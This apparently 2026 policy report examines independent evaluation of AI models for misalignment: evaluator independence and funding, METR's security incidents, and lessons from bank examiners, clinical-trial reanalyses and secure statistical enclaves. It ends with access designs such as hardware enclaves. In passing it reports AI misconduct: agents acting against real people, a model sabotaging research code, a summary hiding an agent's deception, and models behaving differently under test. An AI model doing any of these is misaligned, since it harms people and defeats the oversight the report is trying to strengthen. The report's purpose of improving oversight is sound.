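In October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson said the three had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

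OpenAI disputed this, saying that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work. The November agreements show that it later signed such contracts, but not why it fired the three employees.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since an employee could break a rule on confidential information by giving an evaluator something useful. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the employees shared, what the rules allowed and how the company had treated similar cases, none of which is public.

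Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees less willing to talk. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. He is in a dispute with OpenAI and was repeating what others had told him, so this is weak evidence of how common the fear is. But employees very likely became more careful after seeing a colleague who dealt with evaluators lose his job.

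Both men later criticised the November agreements. Balesni said that shortly before he left, he asked colleagues why evaluators were bargaining over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more, and that nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The published terms support their main complaint, though both men have an obvious grievance.

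### Who pays and who chooses

METR is funded by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, earlier wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from some employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

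It still uses large amounts of free computing from the developers it assesses. It could have paid for the roughly $400,000 of free access it used in the Hugging Face investigation, which was less than 1% of its recent fundraising. The bigger problem is probably that donations can't buy access to an unreleased model. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access involves a trade-off.

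METR has a separate conflict of interest with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute supports METR and has asked it to review the institute's own July incident, in which AI agents acted against real people. METR's policy is to disclose conflicts it cannot remove, and it should disclose this one prominently in the review.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises more serious doubts. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, so Accenture has reason to want Claude to sell well. This appears to be the kind of relationship that the open letter's signatories wanted to rule out.

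The arrangement also fits poorly with Anthropic's own standards. Clubic reports that the company wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, adequate access, freedom to publish, and independence, meaning they hold no shares in Anthropic and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, has said that independence and transparency are critical, and Faculty may well do careful technical work. But a favourable verdict from a paid business partner should not persuade anyone who already doubted Anthropic.

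According to Zvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Someone could read this as proof of Goodfire's independence or as a sign that the two companies are close. Either way, OpenAI selected all four assessors, and evaluators that hope to be chosen next time have a reason to be agreeable.

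### Can evaluators keep secrets?

Developers are more likely to share material with evaluators that can protect it. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only researchers directly involved in an evaluation may know about a private model. Even among themselves, they refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

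METR's six-person team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This addresses much of the concern about information reaching rivals, but it has drawbacks for readers, because fewer people inside METR can check the team's reasoning, and a researcher who sees the same warning sign at two developers may not be free to connect the two cases.

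METR also tells its staff not to base comments about developers on private information, so an employee's silence about a company should not reassure outsiders.

These rules did not prevent two security incidents in 2026. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March. A researcher had left the key on a personal cloud server, where a failure in an AI-written application silently turned off the login check. Over three weeks, the attackers spent about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because it was used to heavy traffic and odd error messages, and because the free credits had no spending limit.

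The second incident was less damaging but more relevant to private evidence. In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its database through its public transcript viewer, and a bug in this entry point could have revealed unpublished data. The database was not supposed to contain sensitive data, but it included some from sensitive models, a category that covers private models and hidden chains of thought. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained any private data.

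METR's disclosure makes its account more believable, since it could have kept quiet about both incidents. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services to separate infrastructure and added monitoring for unusual use of its keys. Still, a developer can fairly cite the May incident as a reason to require evaluators to use company devices or work on its premises.

### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

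Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking early.

The comparison with bank examiners is a good argument for access. Examiners who see a bank's records and talk to its staff every week can notice problems that never appear in an annual report, and METR's team could do the same at Anthropic.

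The comparison is much weaker on staffing. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. Six people trying to read everything an AI developer produces, while designing their own tests, will leave a lot unread. Krell's company may benefit from more auditing, but METR's experience at OpenAI supports his argument, since METR needed AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from a single incident.

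The bigger difference is legal power. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the results. The supervisor can also order the bank to change its behaviour. Anthropic invited METR in, and METR can do no more than publish its findings.

Bank examinations are also mostly confidential. In the United States, the public does not normally see a bank's supervisory rating. People rely on the system partly because the supervisor can act on what it finds without first convincing the public. An evaluator without that power, such as METR, can have an effect only by publishing, so heavy redactions weaken it far more than confidentiality weakens a bank supervisor.

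Banking also shows that payment by the company under examination does not have to compromise the examiner's independence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, is funded largely by fees those banks must pay. The important difference from Accenture's contract is that a bank cannot withhold the fee to punish a critical examiner. Developers could pay into a common fund in the same way, and someone else could choose the evaluators.

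### The White House accord and state law

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page document includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but has no rules on how evaluators should work. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

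OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. That is probably right, but those commitments seem to require little. A developer could apparently meet them by hiring a business partner, limiting the work to one model and reserving the right to approve the report.

The audit laws in Illinois and California could achieve more if they make audits mandatory. For misalignment claims, however, the terms of an audit matter more than the requirement to have one. If the developer can still pick the auditor, restrict the work to released models and keep the report private, the public will learn little more than it does now. It would make a much bigger difference to give auditors a legal right to see internal models and training records, and to require publication of their conclusions and the reasons for any redactions.

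California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Unlike an evaluator, a court can order a company to hand over documents and make employees testify under oath. If the case reaches trial, OpenAI will not get to choose which of its employees answer questions. But the case may take years, and a judge could seal much of the evidence.

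## Restricted access to clinical-trial and official statistical data

Agreements between AI developers and evaluators are a few years old. Medicine and official statistics have much longer experience of letting outsiders check conclusions drawn from confidential data. Drug companies hold the medical records of patients in their trials, and statistical agencies hold census forms, tax records and company accounts. They cannot simply publish this material, so they let approved researchers work with it, usually in a research enclave, and control what the researchers take out.

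### From request to result in medicine

In a clinical trial, doctors record what happens to each patient on case report forms. The company running the trial turns the forms into a dataset, analyses it, writes a long internal report and often publishes a short journal article. The Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Research Data* (2013) reports that Deborah Zarin, then director of the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, said information disappears at each step. She cited a comparison of registry entries and published articles for 100 trials, which found at least one important discrepancy in 82% of the trials.

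A researcher who wants to reexamine patients' records usually has to submit a research question and an analysis plan. The Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015) describes three kinds of reviewer: the company itself, a panel that applies the company's criteria, and an outside body with full authority to decide. Johnson & Johnson gave this authority to the Yale University Open Data Access Project (YODA). Reviewing a plan in advance helps prevent false alarms, which anyone who tries enough comparisons in a large dataset will find by chance. But a reviewer can also reject a question because the answer might embarrass the company, which is a good reason not to let the company decide.

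The researcher then signs a data-use agreement. It typically forbids trying to identify patients, sharing the data with others, or using it to help a competitor get a licence. These agreements often require the researcher to seek publication and to send the company the manuscript, which the company has no right to revise or approve. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The Institute of Medicine could not find a court case that tested a data-use agreement, so it is unclear how well a company could enforce one.

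Several programmes keep the data on a secure server, where researchers can analyse it but not download it. On ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, which a group of drug companies share, researchers can combine trials from different companies but have to use the software provided. This protects the companies as well as the patients, because in some countries a rival could use a copy of the data to get its own version of a drug approved. The companies had some reason to worry, since the Institute of Medicine notes that drug companies, lawyers and consultants made most of the early requests to the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator.

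### Medtronic's data and two independent teams

YODA's first case concerned Infuse, a Medtronic product containing a protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it in spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the spine, instead of taking bone from the patient's hip. *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery* (Aspenberg, 2011) cites a review of 13 company-sponsored trials with 780 patients in total. The trials reported no complications caused by the product. Regulators' databases and studies without company sponsorship described several, including swelling that blocked the airway.

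In June 2011 a medical journal devoted an issue to these criticisms, and the US Senate Finance Committee opened an inquiry. According to *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2*, the committee found that Medtronic was heavily involved in drafting and editing articles by doctors who consulted for it. Within a month of the journal issue, Medtronic announced that it would give its data to Yale for an independent review.

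Yale invited applications and chose two teams, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University. Both received the same material: individual records of 2,091 patients in 17 trials, the trial protocols, internal reports and 1,229 reports of harm sent to the US regulator. Neither team saw the other's methods or findings before publication. They sent any questions to a coordinator at Yale, so they had no direct contact with Medtronic. But a Medtronic representative was among the experts who commented on the drafts.

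The York team found that the published articles gave a fairly accurate picture of the product's benefits but a very poor one of its harms. According to the University of York's *Adverse events under-reported* (2013), the published literature included only about 18.5% of the adverse events (any harm to a patient during or after treatment) recorded in the randomised trials. For the licensed version of the product, the figure was 10.5%. Some articles reported only "serious" or "related" events without defining either word. A reader could not have discovered the omissions from the articles, because each could be accurate about the events it included.

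Low, Ross and colleagues (2017), a group that included members of both teams, later compared the two sets of results in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*. The table gives the chance of each outcome relative to that in patients who did not receive the product, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Bones successfully joined after 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) for all operations | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) for operations from the front; 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) from the back |
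| Cancer within 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer within 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York concluded that the product helped bones to join but reduced pain by too little to matter to patients. Oregon found no proven advantage. Their estimates for joining bones were quite close, but Oregon analysed each type of operation separately. This left fewer patients in each group, so its confidence intervals were wider and included 1, the value for no effect.

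The difference over cancer is more important. Neither team found a clear increase after 48 months, but Oregon reported a significant increase after 24 months. It urged caution because the cases were few and involved different kinds of cancer. Someone who read only York's review would not have known about this result, although York had the same data and no apparent reason to hide it. This is a good reason to appoint two teams, since even an honest and capable team has to make choices that affect what readers learn.

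Richard Kuntz, a Medtronic executive, put the cost of the review at $2.5 million, according to the Institute of Medicine. Removing patients' identities took about 25 people several months, partly because some records were on paper and dated from 1997. Medtronic helped pay for the reviews, but this is less worrying than Anthropic's payments to Accenture because Yale chose the teams and acted as the intermediary between them and the company, and neither team reached the conclusion Medtronic would have wanted. Yale later opened the data to other researchers.

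### The reanalysis of Study 329

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) did not commission the reanalysis of Study 329, and it defended the original article. The trial compared the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, with an older drug and a placebo in 275 adolescents with depression. The 2001 article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective", according to Doshi (2015). In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The allegations also included helping to prepare a misleading journal article.

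In June 2013, researchers campaigning to correct misreported trials asked GSK whether it planned to correct any of its own. GSK gave no sign that it would, so a team decided to reanalyse Study 329. GSK approved the team's analysis plan about five weeks after receiving it. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team followed the trial's original protocol, which the company had written before it knew any results.

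On a depression scale from 0 to 52, patients taking paroxetine improved by 10.7 points on average and those taking the placebo by 9.1. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and it was less than half the protocol's 4-point threshold for a meaningful difference. Paroxetine did no better than the placebo on any other measure in the protocol.

GSK's internal report on the trial, available on the company's website, contained the same results. The 2001 article had reached a different conclusion by emphasising four measures that were not in the protocol, the only ones on which the drug seemed to work. According to the internal report, these measures came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone at the company knew which patients had taken which drug. That would make them more credible, but the team repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of the plan and never received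 any.

Checking the drug's harms required the original case report forms. GSK provided all 275, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop. Jureidini and Nardo (2014) complained in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data* that the interface needed multiple passwords and did not work with outside software. In practice only one person could read the forms, so the team examined 93 of them, those of the 85 patients who had withdrawn and of eight others known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these forms.

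Even so, the forms recorded 23 adverse events in the paroxetine group that were missing from the company's own lists, 12 of them psychiatric. The company had also used a coding system that could record suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues concluded that paroxetine had increased harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Because they chose which forms to read, the number of missing events they found is not a reliable estimate for the whole trial, but it shows that the company's lists were incomplete.

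The team had its own conflicts of interest. One member had testified against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse GSK's documents for a class action over Study 329. The team disclosed this and published its detailed data tables and code, so readers can check the calculations. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data*, GSK replied that the drug's risks were already widely known and that warnings had been on the label for more than a decade. It also pointed out that it had given the team access to the data.

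The original article has been much harder to correct. Other researchers had cited it 451 times by October 2025, some favourably, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then the journal had published a formal warning about it, shortly after a lawyer sued to have it withdrawn. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the lawsuit because the lawyer had not shown that consumer law covered a journal article. The judge did not rule on the science, and the journal was still reviewing the article.

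### How often reanalysis changes a result

Medtronic's trials and Study 329 attracted attention because people already suspected a problem, so these trials are a poor guide to others. Henry observes in *Liberating the data from clinical trials* that reanalysis is rare. The available figures depend heavily on which trials researchers looked at.

*Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) found 37 published reanalyses, 13 of which (35%) led to a different interpretation from the original article's. Entirely independent researchers had carried out only five of the 37. Naudet and colleagues (2018) instead tried to repeat the main analyses of 37 trials themselves, choosing trials from two journals that required authors to share their data. They obtained usable data for only 17 trials, but fully reproduced the main results of 14 of those. Two of the other three contained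 errors that did not change the conclusions.

The first figure is probably too high for trials in general, because a reanalysis that confirms the original result is harder to publish. The second may make trials look too reliable, because researchers who share their data have probably taken more care with it. Nobody knows what Naudet and colleagues would have found in the 20 trials they could not check.

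Navar and colleagues (2016) found that researchers had requested data from only about 15% of the 3,255 trials available on three platforms. Most requests were to study new questions rather than to check the original results. The possibility of a check may still make companies more careful, but the availability of a trial's data doesn't mean that anyone has verified its results.

Cost partly explains the restrictions. Investigators on a large Alzheimer's study estimated that sharing data would account for 10 to 15% of its total cost and take about 15% of their time. The Institute of Medicine warns that the study collected unusually complex brain images and that nobody checked the estimates. Still, someone has to prepare the data and answer questions about it, often after the people who ran the trial have moved on.

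### Secure access to official statistics

Statistical agencies open their confidential data mainly so that researchers can answer new questions, but a second team can use the same arrangements to check the first. Many agencies follow the Five Safes, a framework that originated at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. It divides the decision to grant access into five questions:

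| Element | What the agency asks |
|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a lawful and worthwhile use of the data? |
| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted to follow the rules, and do they know how? |
| Safe settings | Does the place or system prevent unauthorised copying? |
| Safe data | How easily could someone identify a person or company in it? |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results reveal confidential information? |

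The agency considers the answers together, so strong protection in one area can make up for less in another. If it publishes a dataset on its website, it cannot control who uses the data or where, so it must remove a lot of detail. It can leave in much more detail if trained researchers use the data in a locked room.

In the United States, the Census Bureau and its partners run the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, mostly at universities. A researcher proposes a project, passes a background check and takes a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath is punishable by prison or a heavy fine. The researcher works in a secure room, on a terminal that does not store the data. The network now allows some remote access, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure*.

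Before releasing any results, trained staff check whether they could reveal something about an individual or a company. A table entry based on only one or two people is an obvious risk. Staff can more easily miss two tables that are harmless separately but reveal a secret together. Suppose one table gives the total revenue of the 12 manufacturers in a town as $50 million, and another gives the total for the 11 with fewer than 500 employees as $30 million. Anyone can subtract to find that the one large manufacturer earned $20 million. The checker therefore has to consider what researchers have already published as well as the new table.

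Output checkers check whether a result could identify someone, not whether it is correct. A researcher who miscalculates an average can therefore take the wrong figure out of the centre as long as it identifies no one. To find the error, a second researcher would need the original code and permission to use the same data, which can take months to obtain.

OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying medical records, makes it easier for outsiders to check part of a study without seeing any patient's record. Researchers write their code using dummy data and submit it to run on the real records, and the system releases only summary results. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code and a log of every run. Outsiders can therefore look for errors in the method and see whether researchers ran many versions of an analysis but reported only one.

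### Certifying a result without releasing the data

Cascad, a French agency founded by academics in 2019, goes further and checks whether the published numbers are correct. It works with CASD, the centre that gives researchers secure access to confidential French data. An economist who has used this data can send cascad the paper and its code. A reviewer then opens a copy of the economist's working environment inside CASD, with the same data and software, runs the code and compares the output with the paper's tables and figures. Cascad issues a certificate grading how closely they match.

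This kind of certification is the nearest precedent for verifying a finding without releasing the evidence. Readers and journal editors never see the data, but they learn that someone with no stake in the finding reproduced it by running the stated code on the stated data. The agency also states on the certificate exactly what it checked, so readers are less likely to mistake it for a general endorsement.

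Such checks are worth doing even when nobody suspects dishonesty. *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (Pérignon, Akmansoy et al., 2024) describes a test in which cascad reran the code of 168 research teams that had analysed the same financial data. Cascad exactly reproduced only 52% of more than 1,000 results, and the teams had overestimated how reproducible their work was. Many of the mismatches may have been too small to affect a conclusion, but readers could not have told from the papers alone which ones mattered.

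Cascad can certify a paper even if the data is wrong, the method is unsuitable, or the economist tried 20 analyses and submitted the most exciting one, because the code will still reproduce the results. It could have certified the 2001 article on Study 329 if the figures followed from the four measures the company preferred. Someone had to question the analysis, not just repeat it, to discover that those measures were not in the protocol.

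Cascad also depends on the researcher's cooperation, since it checks papers that people submit. It therefore helps honest researchers prove their results more than it helps critics investigate reluctant ones.

### Compelling platforms to give access

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks such as threats to elections or children. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge.

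A researcher applies to a national regulator, often Ireland's because many platforms have their European headquarters there. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator makes the final decision. This is a big improvement on voluntary access because the company does not choose the researcher or the question, and cannot block access just by calling something a trade secret.

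Researchers could apply for private data under the EU's Digital Services Act only from 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Most of the early experience therefore comes from a simpler part of the Act, which gives researchers access to data that is already public on a platform. In October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made public data too difficult to get, often leaving researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access.

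The fine suggests that the Commission is willing to enforce the rules, but it came more than two years after the obligations began to apply to X. If platforms resist sharing posts that anyone can read, they will probably resist sharing internal records even more. A legal right of access is of limited use if the researcher cannot tell whether the data is complete. METR could test for completeness at OpenAI by matching messages to transcripts, but a researcher who receives a single file from a platform may have nothing to compare it with.

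### How well the comparison holds for AI models

A clinical trial's records do not change when someone studies them, so the York and Oregon teams could be sure they were analysing the same data. A language model gives different answers from one run to the next and may behave differently if it recognises a test. The comparison therefore works best for evidence that is already fixed, such as transcripts, training logs and scoring code. A certifier could recount Anthropic's finding that a model sabotaged research code in 12% of trials, much as cascad would recount a figure in an economics paper, but this could not establish how often the model would sabotage code in real use.

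Models also have an advantage over datasets because evaluators can run new tests on them. Le Noury and colleagues could not go back to the adolescents in Study 329 and ask what they had experienced. An evaluator with the right checkpoint can recreate a situation and change one detail, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5. Evaluators with access to a model can therefore answer questions that its developer never thought to ask, provided that the developer keeps the checkpoint.

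Rules on trial data protect drug companies from their rivals as well as protecting patients' privacy, and output checkers protect businesses as well as individuals. Another common objection, that medicine and statistics protect privacy whereas AI developers protect trade secrets and security, is therefore only partly true. But privacy is often easier to protect than trade secrets without losing the evidence. A trial dataset is still useful without patients' names, but if a secret training method causes a model's misbehaviour, removing the method also removes the explanation. Stolen model weights could also harm people who have nothing to do with the developer, which is a reason to design stricter settings for them than GSK's remote desktop.

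The data holder's stake in the findings also matters. The Census Bureau has little reason to care whether an economist finds that a tax cut created jobs. GSK and Medtronic, like AI developers, controlled the evidence about their own products, so the medical cases are the better guide to how a developer might behave when an outsider's findings could cost it money. Both companies gave access only after public criticism. Neither then stopped the researchers from publishing, although GSK's remote desktop limited how much they could read.

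Medtronic and GSK opened their patient records to these researchers voluntarily, with no law requiring it, but medical regulation had already made both companies produce detailed protocols and reports. The Study 329 team could show that the favourable measures were added late because a protocol from before the results still existed. AI developers are not generally required to file a plan before they test a model for misalignment, so an outsider would find it much harder to prove that a developer chose the most favourable measure after seeing the results.

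Two expert teams applied medicine's established methods for combining trials to the same data and still disagreed about whether a product worked. Methods for detecting misalignment are much less settled, so evaluators will probably disagree more, and a single evaluator's verdict on a private model deserves less confidence. A developer could give two evaluators the same transcripts and checkpoints and keep them from seeing each other's work until both had published, as Yale did with the two trial teams.

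Slow reviews are a bigger problem for AI than for medicine. Yale's review took 22 months from Medtronic's agreement to publication, which was tolerable because surgeons were still using the product. METR's review of Anthropic's August report was much quicker but was still two models behind when it came out. An investigation as slow as Yale's could still establish why a model became misaligned, but too late to influence whether the developer used that model.

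## Designs for secure access to AI models

Research enclaves in medicine and official statistics protect confidential data from the researchers who study it. Similar arrangements for AI models often also have to protect the testers' confidential information.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the mutual privacy problem using sets. Let *P* be the information a developer wants to hide, and *R* the information an evaluator needs from the developer. A privacy problem exists if *P* ∩ *R* is not empty, meaning that the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide. The problem is mutual if the developer also needs something the evaluator wants to hide.

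Evaluators want to hide their test questions so that developers cannot train on them. They may want to hide their methods too. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to control emissions properly only during the test. An AI developer would not need to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout. However, the developer needs to know that evaluators are not misusing an unfiltered model, and the easiest way to check is to watch them.

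A test can be worse if evaluators keep their methods secret from the developer. After METR (then known as ARC) audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide most of this help by giving evaluators more access and information, although evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. The extra time seems worth spending when testing a misalignment claim, because a test the developer helped design is a weaker check on the developer.

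The five designs below deal with the problem in different ways.

| Design | What the researcher sends in | What runs | What comes out | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room or laptop | Staff, questions and analysis methods | Analysis on the developer's systems | Notes and a report, after the developer's review | The evaluator trusts the developer to show it the real records; the developer trusts the evaluator's staff |
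| Remote approved queries | Questions or code | The developer's servers, after the developer approves | Answers or summary figures | The evaluator trusts the developer to use the right model and return the true result |
| Hardware enclave | Encrypted tests and scoring code | The tests, on encrypted weights | Only the results both sides agreed to release | Both trust the chip maker and the software |
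| Checkpoint deposit | A request to test a stored model | The stored model, under a public body's control | Results the public body has checked | The developer trusts the body's security; readers trust that it holds the right model |
| Proof of an output's origin | An ordinary request | The developer's model, plus a program that produces the proof | The answer and its proof | Ideally nobody; with a simple signature, whoever holds the key |

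Supervised access is the only design that has been used substantially on the most capable internal models, through METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators routinely query unreleased models remotely, but no developer appears to have let outsiders submit their own code to analyse such a model's internals. Google has tested one of its smaller models in a hardware enclave. Anthropic internally uses a prototype for tracing outputs to weights. Depositing checkpoints with a public body is still only a proposal.

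### Working at the developer's premises

Under supervised access, the evaluator's staff work in the developer's office or on a laptop it provides, and the developer reviews what they take away. This needs no new technology. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, including escorts, background checks, document rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file opened.

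Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Such summaries need care, since METR found that one of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries had obscured an agent's deception.

Working on site suits a model of any size and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. Evaluators can also change direction when they find something odd, as METR did when it asked OpenAI for more transcripts. The main drawback is that the developer can watch evaluators work, so if they suspect that a model hides a certain behaviour, their first search for it reveals the suspicion.

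Evaluators also see only what the developer's systems show them. Comparing one set of records with another, as METR did at OpenAI, helps only partly if the developer supplies both.

### Sending in questions and code

With remote approved queries, a researcher writes an analysis using dummy data, much as OpenSAFELY's users do, and submits the code. The developer reads the code, runs it on the real data and returns the result. For example, the code might examine a model's activations at the point in each of 1,000 transcripts where the model decided whether to cheat. The researcher would receive one score per transcript, and the activations would stay with the developer.

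This protects the developer much better than the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a 2023 proposal for such a system required the developer to see and approve all the audit code. In ordinary remote testing, too, the developer's servers receive every question in readable form. Some developers promise certain customers not to store this data, but evaluators may be unable to verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private questions.

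The developer could also run the code on a better-behaved version of the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version a permanent identifier, which need not reveal how the model works. This would help developers avoid using the wrong version by mistake, but a developer could still deliberately attach the right identifier to the wrong model.

### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the operator of the machine. The developer can put in its weights and the evaluator its tests without either seeing what the other supplied. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how this works:

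1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs these hashes.
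4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the signed hashes with those of the software they expect. If they match, each sends its material over an encrypted connection.
5. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs the tests, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Anthropic and the UK institute tested PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, in an early trial in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets: GPT-2, a small and very old language model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that time. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally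 want to hide. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation, but it did not protect anything confidential.

### Google's double-blind test

The first test with real secrets came two years later. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model already available to the public, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Google could not see the model's responses either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of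 a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not the model's safety. The tests also covered harmful content, not whether the model pursued its own goals. The report's estimate that enclaves slow computation by less than 5% comes from a 2023 article by the chip maker, Nvidia, and was not measured in the pilot.

The evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends. Both sides may want to hide some of their code, so the design lets them redact it if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google's model relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody could check all of the code in this way. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running.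 Google was therefore the developer, the cloud provider and part of the verification system, although an enclave works best when the evaluator does not have to rely on the developer for hosting or verification.

The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would take up 2 terabytes and need at least 25 such processors, not counting the memory it uses while running. Trask, Messing and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of processors. According to the 2024 report, this creates new ways for information to leak, for example through the timing of messages between processors.

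Hardware can also leak secrets. Attackers have broken earlier enclaves by measuring side effects of a computation, such as how long it took, or by causing faults in the chip. If a chip's secret numbers leak, its signature no longer proves anything. The risk depends on where the enclave is. In the developer's own data centre, an attack mainly threatens the evaluator's questions and adds little danger to the weights. On the evaluator's premises, a successful attack could release the weights permanently, so developers have good reason to prefer keeping the enclave in their own data centre.

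Enclaves also leave the developer with a good deal of power, because no code runs until both sides approve it. An evaluator can keep its questions secret but cannot run a kind of test that the developer refuses to allow. Even when both sides cooperate, repeated approvals would slow down follow-up on unexpected results. Enclaves therefore suit a fixed set of questions much better than an open-ended investigation like METR's at OpenAI.

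### Depositing checkpoints with a public body

The developer also chooses which weights to put into an enclave. The chip's signature covers the software, so it can be valid even if the developer supplied a different checkpoint from the one it makes claims about. Depositing checkpoints in advance would make this substitution much harder.

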